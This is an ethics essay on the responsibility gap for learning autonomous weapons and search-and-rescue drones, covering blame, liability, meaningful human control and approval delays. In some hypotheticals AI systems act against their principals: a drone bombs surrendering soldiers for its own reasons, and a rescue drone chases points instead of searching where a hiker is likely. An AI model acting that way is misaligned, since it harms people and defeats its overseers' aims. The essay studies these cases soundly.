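The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a rover on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses and learns which terrain is easy to drive on. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the rover collected the misleading examples by itself after landing.

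Normally, a machine's manual determines who is responsible. Operators can read in it what the machine will do, so they are responsible for how they use it, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. But no manual can describe in advance what a machine that changes its own rules will do. Matthias adds that mistakes are unavoidable when a machine uses reinforcement learning in the field.

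Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. Together, the two papers make this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns in use can come to act in ways that neither its designers nor its operators could control or foresee.
3. If it then causes harm, neither group deserves blame.
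4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm these machines do.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody we could justly hold responsible for the people it kills.
7. So it is wrong to fight with weapons that learn in this way.

Matthias stops at step 5 and thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, while Sparrow continues to the last step. In Sparrow's example, a drone bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering and has its own reasons for bombing them, such as not having to guard prisoners. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. An army could punish the commanding officer anyway, but that might be unfair.

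No weapon in use is known to have reasons of its own, and Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery that may miss. Matthias's version of the argument is more relevant to today's research because it requires only that a system's policy change during use, as a learning search drone's would.

### Launching the machine is a decision

Schmitt (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling it. Anyone who sends a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters into a place where the two mix has committed a war crime, even if the weapon picks the target. A programmer who makes a weapon commit war crimes is also responsible, as is a superior who should have known about the crimes and did nothing.

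According to Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), an officer controls an outcome if it would happen given a certain order and would not happen otherwise. An officer who sends a drone on patrol therefore controls whether there is a risk of it attacking anything, but not whether it attacks one particular truck. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is clearly responsible, although the machine determines who dies.

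Himmelreich also distinguishes being answerable from being to blame. Suppose a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong.

This reply works well for a drone that doesn't learn during its mission. If tests show that 1 attack in 100 hits the wrong target, the officer who launches the drone accepts that risk. But Himmelreich discusses the officer's control and sets aside what the officer could foresee. If the drone learns during the mission and its error rate rises to 1 in 5, the officer chose to launch it but had no reason to expect that rate.

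Miller (2025) argues that people who use a weapon that they know or should know is unpredictable are responsible for the harm it causes. That is fair to an officer who had a warning, but less fair to one who had the manufacturer's assurance that the weapon's learning was safe. Miller also notes that a weapon is more predictable if it can't learn during a mission.

Even when a person approves each attack, it can still be unclear who is responsible. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for destroying a target that software wrongly marked as hostile. Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard soldiers must meet when they act on an AI recommendation, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

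An officer can be morally responsible for a death without having committed a crime. According to *War Torts*, a law journal article, war crimes require wilfulness. Prosecutors could charge someone who recklessly used an indiscriminate weapon in a city, but not someone whose weapon did something unpredictable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about the Zaporizhzhia strike, where the operators had selected a category of target and not the people who died. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates, but Spadaro explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that this rule presupposes a relationship between people.

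### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a related proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard to allow autonomous weapons only if someone has accepted responsibility for their unpredictable actions.

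Either proposal would give victims' relatives someone to question, and a general who had signed might ask harder questions before a launch. But signing doesn't make the general guilty of something nobody could have prevented, just as a mother doesn't become guilty of her son's burglary by offering to go to prison for him.

Miller prefers to share responsibility among the designers, manufacturers, operators and leaders who knew of the risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. This is plausible if an army skipped a test or never told its officers about a known fault. But if ten people share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the other nine. It would be safer to give them separate duties, with one engineer signing for the tests and one officer for the area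 of operation.

### Paying without blame

Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if they were careful, as the keeper of a tiger usually must. Strict liability requires neither intent nor foresight, so the argument's first premise does not apply to it.

Making owners pay for accidents also gives them a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose one search flight in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $2 million. If the rescue service has to pay, accidents cost it an average of $200 a flight. A safety check that halves the risk saves $100 a flight, so the service should buy it if it costs $50 a flight, even if nobody can predict what the next accident will be.

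Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, manufacturers can be liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. But the injured person generally still has to prove that the product was defective.

Strict liability is harder to apply in war. Additional Protocol I can require states to pay compensation for violations of the law of war, but an unpredictable error may not be a violation, and victims in an enemy country have little chance of collecting. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that impose obligations on states and liability on the companies that build the weapons. Compensation would help the victims' families, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for the decision to kill.

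### When the skill came from somebody else's drone

Suppose a volunteer flying club joins the search in the valley and lets its drone share skills with the rescue service's drones. The club's drone has practised only on open hillsides, where it learned that entering a gorge takes time and finds nobody. It has a high score, so the service's drone 5 copies its policy. Drone 5 then skips a gorge, and a hiker there dies of cold. Nobody wrote a rule about skipping gorges, but several people made the death more likely.

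| Who | What they did | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue service | Accepted skills from outside drones | That nobody had tested this skill in a gorge |
| Flying club | Let its drone share | Where the drone had practised, but not where others would use the skill |
| Manufacturer | Made drones prefer skills with high scores | That high scores on easy ground can mislead |
| Pilot | Relied on drone 5's search | Perhaps nothing, if the display marked the area as searched |

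*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this a "many hands" problem, in which no party has complete control over what the agents do together. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour. According to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single end. The club's drone, for example, might have copied part of its policy from another club's drone, which might have copied it from a third. A log could show how the skill was passed along, but it would not establish who is responsible for it.

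The rescue service is probably the best party to hold responsible. It chose to accept outside skills, and it was the only party that knew drone 5 would be searching gorges. Holding it responsible also gives it a reason to test skills before using them. But the club should be responsible if it hid a known fault, and the manufacturer should be responsible if it gave the service no way to inspect or refuse a skill. An army that borrows a recognition model from an ally is in a similar position, because it still has its own duty to verify targets.

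*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* also asks whether all versions of a machine should be responsible for what one of them did. Blaming the other drones would be pointless, but if 40 drones have the skill that led to the hiker's death, the people in charge of the other 39 should act as soon as they learn of the death. Another death would then be foreseeable, so the first premise would no longer excuse them.

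### What meaningful human control requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define meaningful human control, the standard many ethicists want for weapons, in a way that also covers civilian machines. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little real control.

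They set two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

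A system can give correct answers and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack soldiers in a trench. The soldiers raise their hands, and the drone kills them. The drone fails at tracking because their surrender makes no difference to what it does. It may also fail at tracing, even if everyone means well. Perhaps the programmers know that the software can't recognise surrender but assume the officer will allow for this. The officer accepts responsibility but thinks the software can recognise surrender. Then nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

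Teaching the officer what the drone can't do could fix the tracing problem. But if the officer then sent the drone anyway, intending to kill everyone in the trench, the drone would arguably pass both tests, because it would be responding to the officer's reasons. The attack would be a war crime, and the officer would clearly be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behaviour.

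In the rescue case, the search manager wants drone 5 to look first where a hiker is most likely to be dying, but the drone goes where its policy predicts it will collect the most points per minute. The two aims may match on the hillside but not in the gorge, so the drone fails at tracking. It also fails at tracing if the club knows how the policy developed and the manager feels responsible for the hiker, but neither knows what the policy will do in a gorge. A tested warning that drone 5 now skips gorges would give the manager that knowledge and a reason to send another drone there.

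The manager would need such a warning after every important new skill, and a supervisor can absorb only a limited number of them. The definition also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond, or whose reasons count if the manager and the pilot disagree.

Philosophers also disagree about whether human control can end at launch. Wood argues that it can, if the commander has set suitable limits on where the weapon operates and what it may attack. Miller would ban weapons that nobody can stop but allow some that a person supervises. Wood's view is persuasive for a weapon that no longer learns and operates in an empty stretch of sea, but a weapon that still learns would need limits that its learning could not change.

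### Does killing by machine offend human dignity?

Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, however accurate it is. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argues that we owe it to our enemies to have someone take responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow develops the objection that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers.

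A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept. For example, an artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may know nothing about the people it kills. Sparrow can answer that some existing weapons are wrong too, and he makes much the same complaint about anti-personnel mines. But if his objection also applies to many weapons that aren't autonomous, it does less to show that autonomy is the problem.

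The dignity argument doesn't depend on mistakes, so improving the software can't refute it. For the same reason, the argument is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose an attack under human control would kill ten civilians and an autonomous attack would kill two. Anyone who insists on human control out of respect for the dead has to justify eight more deaths. The argument has little force against weapons that shoot down uncrewed drones, since no person is the target.

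### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually behave better in war than people. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to confirm a target before firing, and it doesn't panic or want revenge. Arkin points to a 2006 US military survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

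Schmitt argues from the legal rule that attackers must choose the available weapon likely to harm civilians least, provided they don't lose military advantage. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore force an army to use a more harmful weapon. But the same rule forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would do the job as well with less harm.

*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and the comparison between humans and machines behind it. A frightened soldier may also be the wrong person to compare these weapons with, because the alternative is often a drone pilot far from danger. However, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that drone pilots also suffer from fatigue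 and distress, which can lead to mistakes.

Miller objects that software can't recognise innocence or any other moral property and can only follow substitute rules, such as firing only at figures who carry weapons and wear a certain uniform. This is a serious problem when a commander has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but less so when the target is an incoming missile. A weapon that feels no fear can also still learn to fire too early if its reward depends only on hits.

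Arkin's point may be a better argument for using machines to check soldiers than for replacing them. Suppose a soldier would wrongly fire at 5% of the civilians they encounter, and software would wrongly approve firing at 10%. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree before anyone fires, they will fire at only

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

of civilians. The software is worse than the soldier, yet adding it prevents nine tenths of the soldier's mistakes. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because fog could mislead both and the soldier might come to rely on the software.

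### When waiting for approval costs lives

In a rescue, waiting for a person to decide can be deadly. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose. A rescue drone behind a ridge may similarly be unable to reach an operator.

Suppose a drone detects a signal from a buried skier 15 minutes after an avalanche. It could guide the nearest rescuers there at once, but the pilot needs five minutes to approve. In 1994, Markus Falk and colleagues estimated from Swiss records that 92% of fully buried people were still alive after 15 minutes, but only 30% after 35. If the decline is steady, the chance of survival falls by about 3.1 percentage points each minute, so waiting for approval lowers the skier's chance by about 15 points.

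Requiring the pilot's approval may still be worthwhile if false alarms are common. A false signal that sends the only team the wrong way for ten minutes could reduce another buried skier's chance of survival by about 31 percentage points. If the pilot would catch every false alarm, the drone should act without waiting for approval only when the signal is more than about two thirds likely to be real.

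These figures are only illustrative. The trials measured how well rescue robots found and assessed casualties, not how many people would die while a robot waited for permission. But the case for requiring approval is much stronger for weapons, because a shot can't be undone, while a rescue drone can often help in ways that do little harm if it is wrong, such as dropping a blanket or a radio.

Himmelreich's reasoning also applies to the people who write the approval rule. They control the risk that somebody will have to wait, even though they don't decide that a particular skier will. If the skier dies during those five minutes, they should be able to explain why they accepted that risk.
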